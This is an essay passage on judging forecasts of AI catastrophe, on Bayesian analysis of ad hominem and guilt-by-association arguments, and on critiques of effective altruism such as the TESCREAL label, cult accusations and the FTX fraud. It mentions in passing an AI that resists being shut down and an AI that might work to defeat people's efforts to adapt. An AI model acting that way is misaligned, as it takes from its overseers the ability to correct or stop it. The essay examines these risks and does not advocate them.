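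A reference class of past forecasts is useful for judging a new one when the feature they share affects how forecasts turn out. Miller took his date for the end of the world from the Book of Daniel, which has no causal connection with that event, so his failure is weak evidence about forecasts based on how machines behave. Ehrlich reasoned from population and food supply, which do affect famine, and he was still wrong. He wrongly assumed that people would not adapt, and a critic can fairly ask whether people who warn about AI are assuming the same thing. They reply that an AI, unlike a famine, might try to defeat people's efforts to adapt.

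Karnofsky prefers to rank today's AI forecasts with Asimov's and Clarke's or higher, because the AI forecasts rest on surveys, long reports and training in probability, whereas the novelists were mostly guessing. He thinks the AI forecasts deserve serious attention even from someone who cannot tell whether they are as good as Asimov's or as poor as Heinlein's. But effort improves accuracy less than one might hope. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to expertise. Tetlock and colleagues found that, over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders.

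Suppose predictions of doom come true 0.1% of the time, and species that meet a more capable competitor die out 30% of the time. Someone who puts 90% of the weight on the first class of cases and 10% on the second would estimate the risk from AI at about 3%. With weights of 80% and 20%, the estimate would be about 6%. Almost all of the estimate comes from the second class, so a person can nearly double it by changing their mind about which cases are similar, without learning anything new about AI.

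## How discrediting a source changes belief in a claim

At a town meeting, a plumber named Doyle says there is lead in the drinking water. Nobody has tested it. One neighbor replies that Doyle has been to prison for fraud. Another says the local flat-earth society complains about the water too. Someone else has heard that Doyle got the idea from a dream, and a woman at the back thinks he believes it only because he likes to feel important.

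The remark about prison is an ad hominem (Latin for "to the person") argument, which uses something bad about the person making a claim as a reason to think the claim is false or not worth accepting. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds. An abusive ad hominem attacks the speaker's character or knowledge. A circumstantial one points to a motive, such as money. A tu quoque ("you too") points to an inconsistency, as when a patient ignores advice to quit smoking because the doctor smokes.

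Guilt by association argues against a claim by citing something bad about other people who accept it or are connected with the speaker. Its best-known form is the comparison to Hitler, which Fallacy Files' *The Hitler Card* divides into attacks on ideas and attacks on people or groups.

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from how it arose. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are wrong. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, whose father was arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The father's claim is true even if she was right about his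 motives.

All of these arguments are fallacies if the conclusion is that the water is clean, since Doyle's past has no effect on the water. But most people at the meeting can't test the water, so they have to decide how much to trust Doyle, and a fraud conviction could reasonably affect that decision.

### What an assertion is worth

Say that before the meeting you put the chance of lead in the water at 5%. How much Doyle's announcement should change this depends on his source reliability, meaning how well his assertions track the truth. The rule is the one that applied to the phone call about the kangaroo:

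posterior odds = prior odds × P(assertion if the claim is true) / P(assertion if the claim is false)

P stands for probability. A 5% chance equals odds of 1 to 19. If Doyle would make this announcement 80% of the time when there was lead and 10% of the time when there was none, the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 19, or a chance of about 30%. Here is the same calculation for less reliable versions of Doyle.

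| Speaks up if there is lead | Speaks up if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of lead after he speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 1.3% |

Now a neighbor proves that Doyle sells water filters and gives the same speech in every town. Your estimate should drop from 30% back to 5%, but no lower, because a speech that is the same whether the water is clean or dirty gives you no information about yours. Discrediting a source removes its support for a claim but does not make the claim less likely than it was before the source spoke.

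The exception is a source who tends toward falsehood, like the Doyle in the bottom row. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, note that a liar's claim should make you consider the opposite more likely. Such people are probably rarer than their opponents think. To be wrong more often than chance, you usually have to know the truth and want to hide it, like a broker selling shares he knows are worthless. Someone who is careless or ignorant will sometimes be right by accident.

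Your estimate can also fall below 5% for reasons unrelated to lying. If you chose 5% partly because of a newspaper article, and you learn that Doyle was its only source, discrediting him should lower the 5% too. You may also notice who doesn't support the claim. If university chemists test the water every week and only Doyle and the flat-earthers complain, the chemists' silence is evidence that the water is safe. The flat-earthers' complaints would be evidence of safety only if they were less likely to complain when the water really did contain lead.

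Doyle's reliability matters less once there is better evidence. Suppose a laboratory uses a test that detects lead 95% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when it is absent. After a positive result, the chance of lead is 98% if Doyle is the reliable man in the top row and 83% if his word carries no information. After a second positive result from an independent laboratory, the chance is above 99.7% in either case.

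Discrediting a source lowers your belief in a claim less if you already had good reasons to believe it. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) compares a tip to invest in the speaker's company with a doctor's advice to quit smoking. Its model assumes that an unreliable source asserts things at random. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the investment is good becomes 99.5% confident if she fully trusts the speaker. If she then learns that he is a sociopath, and now thinks there is only an even chance that he is reliable, her confidence falls to 75%. A listener who starts out 80% confident that she should quit smoking becomes 99.9% confident if she fully trusts the doctor. Her confidence falls only to 92% if she then learns that he smokes and loses just as much trust in him.

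Discrediting a source also matters less when listeners can check the argument themselves. If Doyle says that the pipes are lead and that anyone can see this by scratching one with a coin, his prison record has no bearing on the result. His record might still matter to the rest of his case, because a skilled arguer can mislead people with true statements. Doyle may have left out that the water company adds phosphate, which coats the inside of the pipes and keeps most of the lead out of the water.

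### How people respond to attacks on a source

In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 97 sixth-form students in Wales read short dialogues about topics such as the safety of a new drug. The speaker said that either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, and cited either the journal *Science* or a mass email from "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, which were especially high when *Science* reported fifty experiments. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a report of fifty experiments is only as believable as its source. If there is a 40% chance that a source is reporting at random, even the strongest evidence it reports can't justify raising a 50% belief above 80%.

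Oaksford and Hahn tested how ad hominem attacks affect belief in a claim. They gave 32 psychology students 16 dialogues. In each, one character had heard someone make a claim, such as that Fords drive better than other cars, and a second character attacked that person, for instance by saying that he knew nothing about cars. The students rated how strongly the first character should believe the claim after the attack, and then how strongly the character had believed it before. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.50 before the attack and 0.37 after it. It fell from 0.71 to 0.52 when the character had strongly believed the claim, but only from 0.29 to 0.25 when the character had strongly disbelieved it, presumably because there was little support left to remove.

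Oaksford and Hahn's formula accounted for 96% of the variation in these results. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they adjusted four starting beliefs by hand to fit eight averages.

*Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) avoided this problem in three experiments on the argument that an idea is bad because Hitler favored it. In two of them, the researchers calculated how convincing the argument should be from probabilities the participants had stated. In the third, they supplied the relevant frequencies. The participants' ratings closely matched the calculations, without any adjustment afterward.

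For example, someone might think that Hitler favored 20% of good policies and 40% of bad ones. If they know nothing else about a policy and give it an even chance of being good, learning that Hitler favored it should lower that chance to 33%. The argument therefore has some value, at least for a listener who knows nothing else about the policy. But Nazi Germany also campaigned against smoking, and anyone who has read about lung cancer has much better evidence about smoking than Hitler's opinion. The close match also shows only that people's conclusions fit their assumptions about Hitler, which may be wrong.

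People sometimes take a disliked source's support for a claim as evidence against it. *Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016) surveyed 252 eligible US voters, more than half of them Democrats, in the summer of 2015. They read a dialogue in which one character had no idea whether an unnamed policy was good, which Madsen treated as a 50% chance, and then learned that a presidential candidate had supported or attacked it. When Bernie Sanders supported the policy, voters put the chance that it was good at 65% on average. An attack by Donald Trump raised the average almost as much, to 64%, while his support lowered it to 31%.

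Participants also estimated that someone who was neither trustworthy nor politically expert would support 18% of good policies and 71% of bad ones. By these estimates, doing the opposite of what that person recommends would work better than following the advice of many honest people. Treating a person's support as evidence against a policy can be reasonable, because whether a policy is good depends partly on your aims, and a politician with opposite aims will tend to support policies you dislike. It is much harder to justify doing this with a factual claim, such as that there is lead in the water or that an AI system resisted being shut down, because your opponents have no general tendency to be wrong about such facts.

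Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard evidence of a witness's bad character. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatai and Oaksford (2015) report an experiment on everyday arguments in which people were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant to the truth of the conclusion. They think it highly unlikely that anyone can switch off this sensitivity in court. Although they are extrapolating from everyday arguments to courtrooms, their view suggests that telling people to ignore an attack may not undo its effect.

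### Which attacks do the most damage

The experiments so far suggest that people respond fairly sensibly, but Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) found less sensible responses in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They showed 439 college students, and later 199 adults from 39 US states, a series of invented or unfamiliar scientific claims. In one, a Dr. Martinez says that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence that attacked the study, the scientist or both. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale. The table gives the average loss of support, in points, for each kind of attack.

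| Content of the extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
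| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The top four attacks did not differ reliably in their effects, and neither of the bottom two had a reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected an attack on both the data and the scientist to do the most damage, but an allegation of fabricated data hurt a claim no more than an allegation that the study lacked a control group. This makes some sense, because once a study provides no support for a claim, attacking the scientist as well can't reduce that support further.

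Treating a consulting fee as seriously as fabricated data is harder to defend. Fabricated data provide no support for a claim, whereas a paid consultant may have run an honest trial. People also ignored sloppiness, though it deserved some weight because careless researchers make more mistakes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that doubts about people's honesty and motives damage trust more than doubts about their ability. People may also have ignored sloppiness because the evidence for it was weaker. An official investigation had found the fabrication, while the charge of sloppiness was only colleagues' opinion.

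Barnes and colleagues did not measure what people believed before any scientist had made the claim, so the results can't show whether the attacks pushed belief below that level. The results do suggest that alleging a financial motive discredits a warning more than questioning the speaker's competence does. Opponents of vaccines seem to know this already, since 91% of anti-vaccine websites claim that medicine is full of conflicts of interest, according to figures Barnes and colleagues cite.

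### Stigma without a reason

In those experiments, most of the attacks could have some bearing on the claim. Other psychologists have linked people who have nothing relevant in common. In 2003 Michelle Hebl and Laura Mannix reported that people rated a male job applicant lower after seeing him with an overweight woman than with a woman of average weight. Just being near her was enough to lower his ratings. A good worker is as likely as a bad one to sit next to an overweight woman, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ratings should not have changed.

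In experiments that Eva Walther published in 2002, people came to dislike a neutral face after repeatedly seeing it next to a disliked one. The dislike also spread to a third person who had appeared with the neutral face but never with the disliked one. An attack can also make the attacker look worse. John Skowronski and colleagues found in 1998 that people come to see a speaker as having the traits the speaker describes in others. Someone who tells you about a cruel acquaintance will seem a little crueler, even if you have no logical reason to think so.

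These are biases rather than inferences, since the associations gave participants no information about the person they were judging. Participants rated people, not factual claims, so the studies do not directly show that stigma from a speaker's associates makes people doubt what the speaker says. But Barnes and colleagues found that doubts about a scientist's honesty make people doubt the scientist's claims, and irrelevant stigma plausibly sometimes has the same effect.

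### Is it ever legitimate to attack the speaker?

Twentieth-century textbooks mostly treated ad hominem arguments as fallacies, but many philosophers now accept that some are legitimate. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that people often accept an argument's premises on the speaker's word. In his example, Marla accuses her sister Carla of stealing her shoes, and Carla tells their mother that she was asleep. The mother has never caught Carla in a lie and has caught Marla in many, so she believes Carla. Marla complains that her mother is biased against her. Bondy agrees, but he thinks the bias is justified.

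Even a justified low opinion of someone can be irrelevant to their argument. Bondy gives the example of a critic who rejects Trump's argument that torture keeps America safe because Trump is "kind of a jerk", though unpleasant people can be right about what works. A record of false statements about national security would be more relevant, at least if the critic had only Trump's word that torture is effective.

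In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, Aikin (2025) lists competence, sincerity and fairness as three things that make it reasonable to take someone's word. Evidence that a speaker lacks one of them is a reason to give their word less weight. It can't make a valid argument invalid, because the point of giving an argument is that listeners no longer have to rely on the speaker. But most everyday arguments can be undermined by information they omit, so listeners still have to trust the speaker not to have left out anything important. For example, if someone tells you that the young people with book bags on a campus are probably students, this sounds reasonable until you learn that they are all wearing visitor badges.

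Pragma-dialectics, a rival school of thought developed largely at the University of Amsterdam, judges arguments by whether they help two people resolve a disagreement. One of its rules is that neither side may prevent the other from expressing a view or a doubt. An ad hominem attack breaks this rule if its purpose is to disqualify someone from the discussion, even if the accusation is true. But if a speaker appeals to an authority, the other side may fairly question that authority.

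*The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports a test of whether ordinary people share this standard. Researchers asked 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils to rate how reasonable the replies were in 48 short dialogues. In one, a speaker doubts that smoking causes cancer, citing some studies against it, and the other person answers that everyone knows the tobacco industry sponsors the speaker's research. The researchers classed this reply as a fallacy. In the Bayesian treatment, it is a good reason to trust the speaker less, although it doesn't refute the studies.

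Oaksford and Hahn summarize a later series of these experiments, in which people rated personal attacks as less reasonable than replies that broke no rule. They rated abuse the least reasonable kind of attack, and they judged attacks more strictly in scientific discussions. But when Oaksford and Hahn asked how convincing such attacks were, the ones that broke the rule lowered belief about as much as one that didn't. That one was aimed at a researcher who boasted of her integrity but turned out to have tampered with her results twice. The experiment had 32 participants and only one example of each kind of attack, so it could easily have missed a difference. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, since people can be influenced by an attack they find unfair.

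The two theories also differ in subject, since pragma-dialectics is about how to conduct a discussion and the Bayesian treatment is about what to believe after it. The townspeople can give Doyle's word little weight and still let him finish his speech, because they may never hear about the coin if they shout him down.

Even a fair attack can have bad effects, and Bondy describes the philosopher Audrey Yap's view that an unfair one can keep damaging a speaker after everyone has recognized it as unfair. If someone dismisses Sue's argument by saying that women can't reason, the audience may reject the remark and still want to hear the argument from somebody else. Aikin adds that mocking an opponent warns your allies that they will be mocked too if they start to agree with that person. He also cites an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, some with hostile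 comments underneath. Among readers who already had an opinion, those who saw the comments became more extreme in their views.

People whose critics offer only insults may conclude that the critics have no arguments and that their own case must be strong. Aikin thinks this inference is tempting but unreliable, partly because people notice their opponents' personal attacks and excuse their own side's. An effective altruist who has read many jokes calling the movement a cult may not have read its best critics. Aikin advises avoiding personal attacks, even relevant ones, if there is any other way to make the point.

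### Telling relevant associations from irrelevant ones

Anyone who hears an attack by association can ask a few questions about it.

1. *Would the association make the speaker more likely to assert this claim if it were false?* Doyle's filter business would, but his membership in a bowling club wouldn't. Sometimes the effect could go either way. An employee of an AI company might exaggerate the dangers to make its products sound powerful or play them down to avoid regulation, so a critic needs evidence about which of these is happening.

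2. *Does the speaker share the trait that makes the associates unreliable?* Flat-earthers are unreliable because they weigh evidence badly. A chemist who agrees with them about lead in the water does not thereby weigh evidence as they do. Similarly, the bundle of seven ideologies that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL is useful for judging a particular claim only if the people who make it share a way of reasoning that leads to errors about such claims.

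3. *Is the group worse than comparable groups?* Any movement with thousands of members will include some liars and crooks. If 1% of its members have committed fraud, and so have 1% of similar people outside it, then a list of its frauds, however long, is no reason to trust its members less than anyone else.

4. *Does the objection apply equally to the other side?* Doyle would profit from a lead scare, but the water company would have to pay for new pipes. If you discount one side for its financial interests, you should discount the other side as well.

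5. *How much of the case depends on the speaker's word?* The less it does, the less the association matters. The EA money behind the AI Impacts surveys is a good reason to read their questions carefully. Someone who has read them and found them fair has much less reason to care who paid.

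## The arguments that effective altruism is a cult or a bundle of bad ideologies

Doyle's fraud conviction would be a good reason not to make him the town's treasurer, but someone should still test the water. Critics use associations to attack four different things about effective altruism: its factual claims, especially the one about AI risk; its judgment about people and evidence; its moral aims; and its fitness to hold power. Here too, a fact that counts against the movement on one of these may be irrelevant to another.

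### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, published a paper in *First Monday* about why people are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do almost any intellectual task. They traced the effort to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human bodies and minds. The extropians, who organized in 1988, were the first modern transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect AI to start improving itself and cause a sudden break in history. Modern cosmists want our descendants to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

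In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to save space. Whenever they mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, had helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They needed similar lists for other people they mentioned.

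*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes what Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies have in common, starting with their roots in eugenics. The early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. California forcibly sterilized people it considered unfit from 1909 until 1979, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley wrote that humanity could transcend itself, an idea he called transhumanism, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. After the invention of genetic engineering, a second wave of eugenicists hoped to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres consider modern transhumanism part of this wave and the other six ideologies related to transhumanism.

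Followers of these ideologies also expect AGI to bring either paradise or the end of the world. Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of the early eugenicists are still common among these followers, and cite their preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, coauthor of *The Bell Curve*. Finally, the ideologies have very rich backers, who Gebru and Torres say have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

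They conclude from this that nobody can design adequate tests for an AI system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for. Globaia's example is Galactica, a Meta model advertised as able to summarize papers, solve math problems and more. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. Gebru and Torres add that the race to build AGI uses vast amounts of energy and data in ways that harm people who are already badly off, and that it lets companies describe themselves as protecting humanity while they release unsafe products. They want researchers to build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

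Huxley's views on eugenics have no bearing on the strength of the argument about testing. Many people who fear an AI takeover accept a very similar argument, since they also think nobody can show that such a system is safe. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to the AI companies on that question.

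### Descent from eugenics

*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, traces effective altruism to MacAskill, Ord and Singer, and denies that any of them is a eugenicist. It adds that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make someone a eugenicist. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres disagrees about Singer, who argued in *Should the Baby Live?* (1985, with Helga Kuhse) that it can be right to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Many people find this position appalling, but their objection is to what Singer wrote and does not depend on any connection to Huxley.

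The later ideologies' link to eugenics could matter if they had kept a mistaken assumption from it. The best candidate is the idea that people, and then machines, can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Pinker attacks the same idea without mentioning eugenics, and his dispute with Alexander depends on what machines can do. Knowing the history of eugenics can help a reader choose which assumption to examine, but it doesn't establish whether that assumption is false.

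Torres says in the same conversation that transhumanism is uncontroversially a kind of eugenics, one that philosophers call "liberal" because people would choose enhancements for themselves. The label is defensible, but it easily leads to what Alexander named the noncentral fallacy, which is judging an untypical member of a category as if it were typical. His best-known example is calling Martin Luther King a criminal. King did break the law, but people dislike criminals mainly because they hurt others for selfish reasons, which King did not do. Similarly, the word "eugenics" makes people think of forced sterilization, and much of what makes that horrifying is the force, which is absent when someone chooses to take a drug to improve her own memory.

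Torres answers that a liberal program of eugenics would restrict people's freedom in practice. If so, it would share the feature that made the old kind so terrible. This is a prediction about what would happen if enhancement became common, and it needs its own evidence.

### Shared members and shared money

Brennan accepts that the bundle describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant who visited the United States would similarly notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all of them, although an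 effective altruist can easily worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

The supposed members of the bundle also attack one another. Goertzel (2026), the leading modern cosmist, accuses the effective altruist network in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* of manipulating the media to spread fear of AI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. The two groups may hope for the same future, but they disagree about whether AI is likely to kill everyone first, which is the question that matters for the AI risk claim.

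*Against TESCREALISM* objects that a critic can group any idea with bad ones. An opponent of democracy could define "Demotism" as every ideology based on the rule of the people, include fascism and communism, and blame the whole group for millions of deaths. To make this a real argument, the opponent would have to show that something democracy shares with fascism and communism caused the deaths.

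Defenders of the label can reply that Gebru and Torres did not invent the connections. Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute, and early investments in DeepMind by Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic, most of the $704 million it raised in its first year. These people can have influence even though they disagree, because rivals can shape an industry together. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru recalls that people who talked about superintelligence used to be on the fringe of AI, where she could avoid them. Later they were behind so much of the funding that she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Her complaint is about their power, and it could be fair even if they are right about the danger.

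But such lists need careful reading. Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under xAI, Musk's AI company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

Other critics explain why these ideas appeal to the rich. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. But effective altruism tells rich people to give much of their money away, although it can also flatter them for having made so much. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a related suspicion that elites worry about extinction because few of AI's smaller harms would affect them. If that is right, other people should help set the priorities. But the suspicion can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction, and treating it as a reason to put that chance near zero is Bulverism.

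### Counting future people

Torres also objects to effective altruism and longtermism as ideas. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres describes both as having dystopian tendencies. Elsewhere, in a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres argues that a longtermist must think the worst thing about an AI apocalypse is that trillions of future people would never be born, not that 8 billion living people would die. On this reasoning, it could be right to neglect or even harm people today for the sake of people who do not exist.

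Brennan replies that climate policy also requires living people to make sacrifices for future ones, and that large effective altruist funders divide their money between helping living people and helping future ones. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who believes AI might kill us in 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

How far this is true depends on how much a donor can reduce the risk. Suppose she can either save 1,000 lives with bednets or slightly reduce the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. If she counts only people alive today, the AI work is better when it reduces that chance by more than 1 in 8 million. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average, so she wouldn't need longtermism to choose the AI work. A reduction of 1 in a billion would save only 8, so she would buy bednets. But if she also counted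 the 10⁵⁸ digital people who Bostrom estimated could one day exist, even that reduction would far outweigh saving 1,000 lives.

Torres's objection is therefore strong against anyone whose argument is a Pascal's mugging. Gebru says someone made such an argument to her more than ten years before the Truthdig event. Brennan denies that any significant number of people have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance, and says those who worry about AI generally expect it soon. Both may be right, since people sometimes defend a decision with a more dramatic argument than the one that persuaded them.

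### Is effective altruism a cult?

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and links to a detailed December 2025 essay making the case. Torres also compares its leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in mansions. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* similarly describes group houses, members who lose their spark, polyamory, and privileges for those at the top. These privileges included a fifteenth-century manor house outside Oxford, which an effective altruist organization bought for £15 million. The magazine calculates that spending the same money on malaria prevention would have saved 3,458 lives.

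Criticism of the manor purchase is fair because it applies effective altruism's own standard of cost-effectiveness. The buyers could answer that the house can be resold and that conferences held there might raise more than it cost, but they would need figures to show it. The purchase casts doubt on their judgment, and perhaps on whether they live by their principles, but it isn't evidence about AI.

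In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) uses the history of the rationalists to ask whether the public should trust their warnings. The essay describes a December 2025 ceremony in a Berkeley music hall, attended by nearly 500 people, some of whom worked on building or controlling AI. A choir sang as the chandeliers went out one by one, and the organizer, his voice breaking, told the audience he did not think "we're gonna make it". Duncan observes that the evening supplied fellowship, ritual and a shared story, as religions do. The essay also covers a Harry Potter fan novel that drew in recruits, workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter group whose members have been linked to six deaths.

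The ceremony could affect how much weight to give the members' warnings. If a belief brings a person friends, a place to live and a job, that person has a lot to lose by giving it up and will probably be slow to notice evidence against it. But the belief may also have come first, since people who think they will die soon have a reason to gather and sing about it. The ceremony alone cannot show whether the belief led people to join the community or came from belonging to it. A better test would be whether members changed their estimates after leaving, when they no longer had these things to lose. Even if most of them lowered their estimates, that would be little reason to discount the warnings of people such as Hinton, who became alarmed after a career outside the community.

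"Cult" can also involve the noncentral fallacy. The word makes people think of Jonestown, where more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in 1978. Such groups are dangerous because a leader controls the members' lives, cuts them off from outsiders and punishes anyone who disagrees. A coercive workshop has at least one of these features, unlike a candlelit ceremony. Effective altruism as a whole has no single leader, and in 2022 its members ran a contest that offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. A skeptic may reply that a group can pay for criticism it finds comfortable. Duncan's essay has a section on dissent among Yudkowsky's followers, which suggests that they allow some disagreement. Some small groups within these communities may well have been cults, but it is much harder to justify calling someone a cult member because she gives a tenth of her salary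 to buy bednets.

A critic who judges the whole movement by the splinter group is attacking a "weak man". The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin used this term for a relative of the straw man in which the critic picks the real opponent who is easiest to beat, instead of inventing a position that nobody holds. People also use it for judging a group by its worst members. This is harder to spot than a straw man because every fact in it may be true. *Against TESCREALISM* compares it to condemning a college because a small cult once formed there. Brennan condemns the death threats that Torres has received but makes the same point about them. If even one person in 10,000 thinks that such threats are acceptable, every prominent critic will get some.

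Criticizing the people who run the movement is not a weak man argument, and neither is asking what everyone else did when they learned about the worst members. If respected figures knew that a workshop was harming people and kept recommending it, that would be evidence about their judgment, even if few people attended.

### Should odd people set policy?

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine that the United States had left drones almost unregulated. In this scenario, the country gives fortunes to young graduates and bloggers who believe that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to exterminate humanity, instead of paying aviation experts to study collisions with passenger jets. These "Drone Safety Researchers" live in the same group houses as the drone companies' employees and go to the same sex parties. The companies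 propose a cartel to prevent the dog apocalypse, with the researchers overseeing it. Meanwhile, a drone has landed on Great Aunt Trudy's head outside Costco. Greenwood thinks this is almost exactly how the country is handling AI, and a caption at the top of the essay calls the argument "basic bayesian inference".

Bayesian inference can use facts about who is speaking. Suppose that 60 of every 100 warnings from aviation engineers are sound, but only 2 of every 100 from the dog theorists. If you knew nothing else about a warning, you should give it a 60% chance of being true if it came from an engineer and 2% if it came from a dog theorist. But the 2% figure is low because dogs are not going to grow thumbs, and it would be just as low if the theorists led conventional lives. To apply it to AI researchers, Greenwood has to assume that their fear is equally silly. Nobody is spending billions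 of dollars to breed dogs with thumbs, whereas several companies openly say that they are trying to build superintelligent machines.

Greenwood's point about insularity is better. Suppose ten researchers conclude that AI is dangerous, and each is twice as likely to conclude this if it is true as if it is false. If they worked independently, their agreement should multiply your odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If nine of them got the idea from the tenth at parties, their agreement should only double your odds. The parties matter here because the researchers talk at them, and talking at a chess club would have the same effect.

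Insularity matters even more when deciding who should hold power. A regulator who lives with the people she regulates may be reluctant to fine them, and she may never meet anyone whose job is at risk or who has lost money to an AI scam. Greenwood complains that well-funded safety groups neglect such worries, which the public increasingly shares, and that experts with more ordinary concerns have lost their jobs. These objections don't depend on the fear of extinction being foolish. If AI could kill everyone, it would be even more important for regulators not to be friends with the people they regulate.

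*EA Safety* (Rao 2026), an essay by a blogger with many friends in the movement, shows how this concern can grow without any change of opinion about AI. Rao had long regarded the rationalists as mostly harmless, but now thinks they are too consequential to ignore. Their influence is a good reason to examine them closely and to give other people a say. Excluding people simply for being odd would be a mistake, since those who notice an unfamiliar danger first are likely to be unusual in other ways too. A committee of conventional people who all knew each other and had the same funder would be just as unfit to regulate AI alone.

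### The FTX fraud

Torres begins the case against effective altruism with Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill met him for lunch in 2012 and encouraged him to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street, worked for a time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He became one of the movement's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a jury convicted him of fraud the following year, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

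Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since nobody believed the arguments because they thought he was honest about customer deposits, but it does call into question the judgment of the people who promoted him. They belonged to a movement that prides itself on weighing evidence, and *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that colleagues had warned some of its leaders about him years earlier. In their defense, professional investors who stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars also missed the problem.

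It is harder to say whether the movement's moral aims contributed. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected amount of good by 2%, so someone who cares only about the expected amount should never stop. After ten rounds, the expected amount is up by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 840. A critic can reasonably argue that a movement that teaches people to maximize expected good will attract some who gamble like this. The critic can also argue that gamblers who expect to do enormous good with their winnings may find it easier to excuse using other people's money.

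Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, that every large movement includes some people who do evil, and that the movement's career advisers at 80,000 Hours have consistently told people not to take harmful jobs. This is a good reply to the claim that effective altruism recommends fraud, but it is less convincing against the claim that the movement's way of reasoning is dangerous in the hands of reckless people. An ordinary member who had never met Bankman-Fried could fairly dismiss him as a weak man, but the movement's leaders cannot, because they had held him up as a model.

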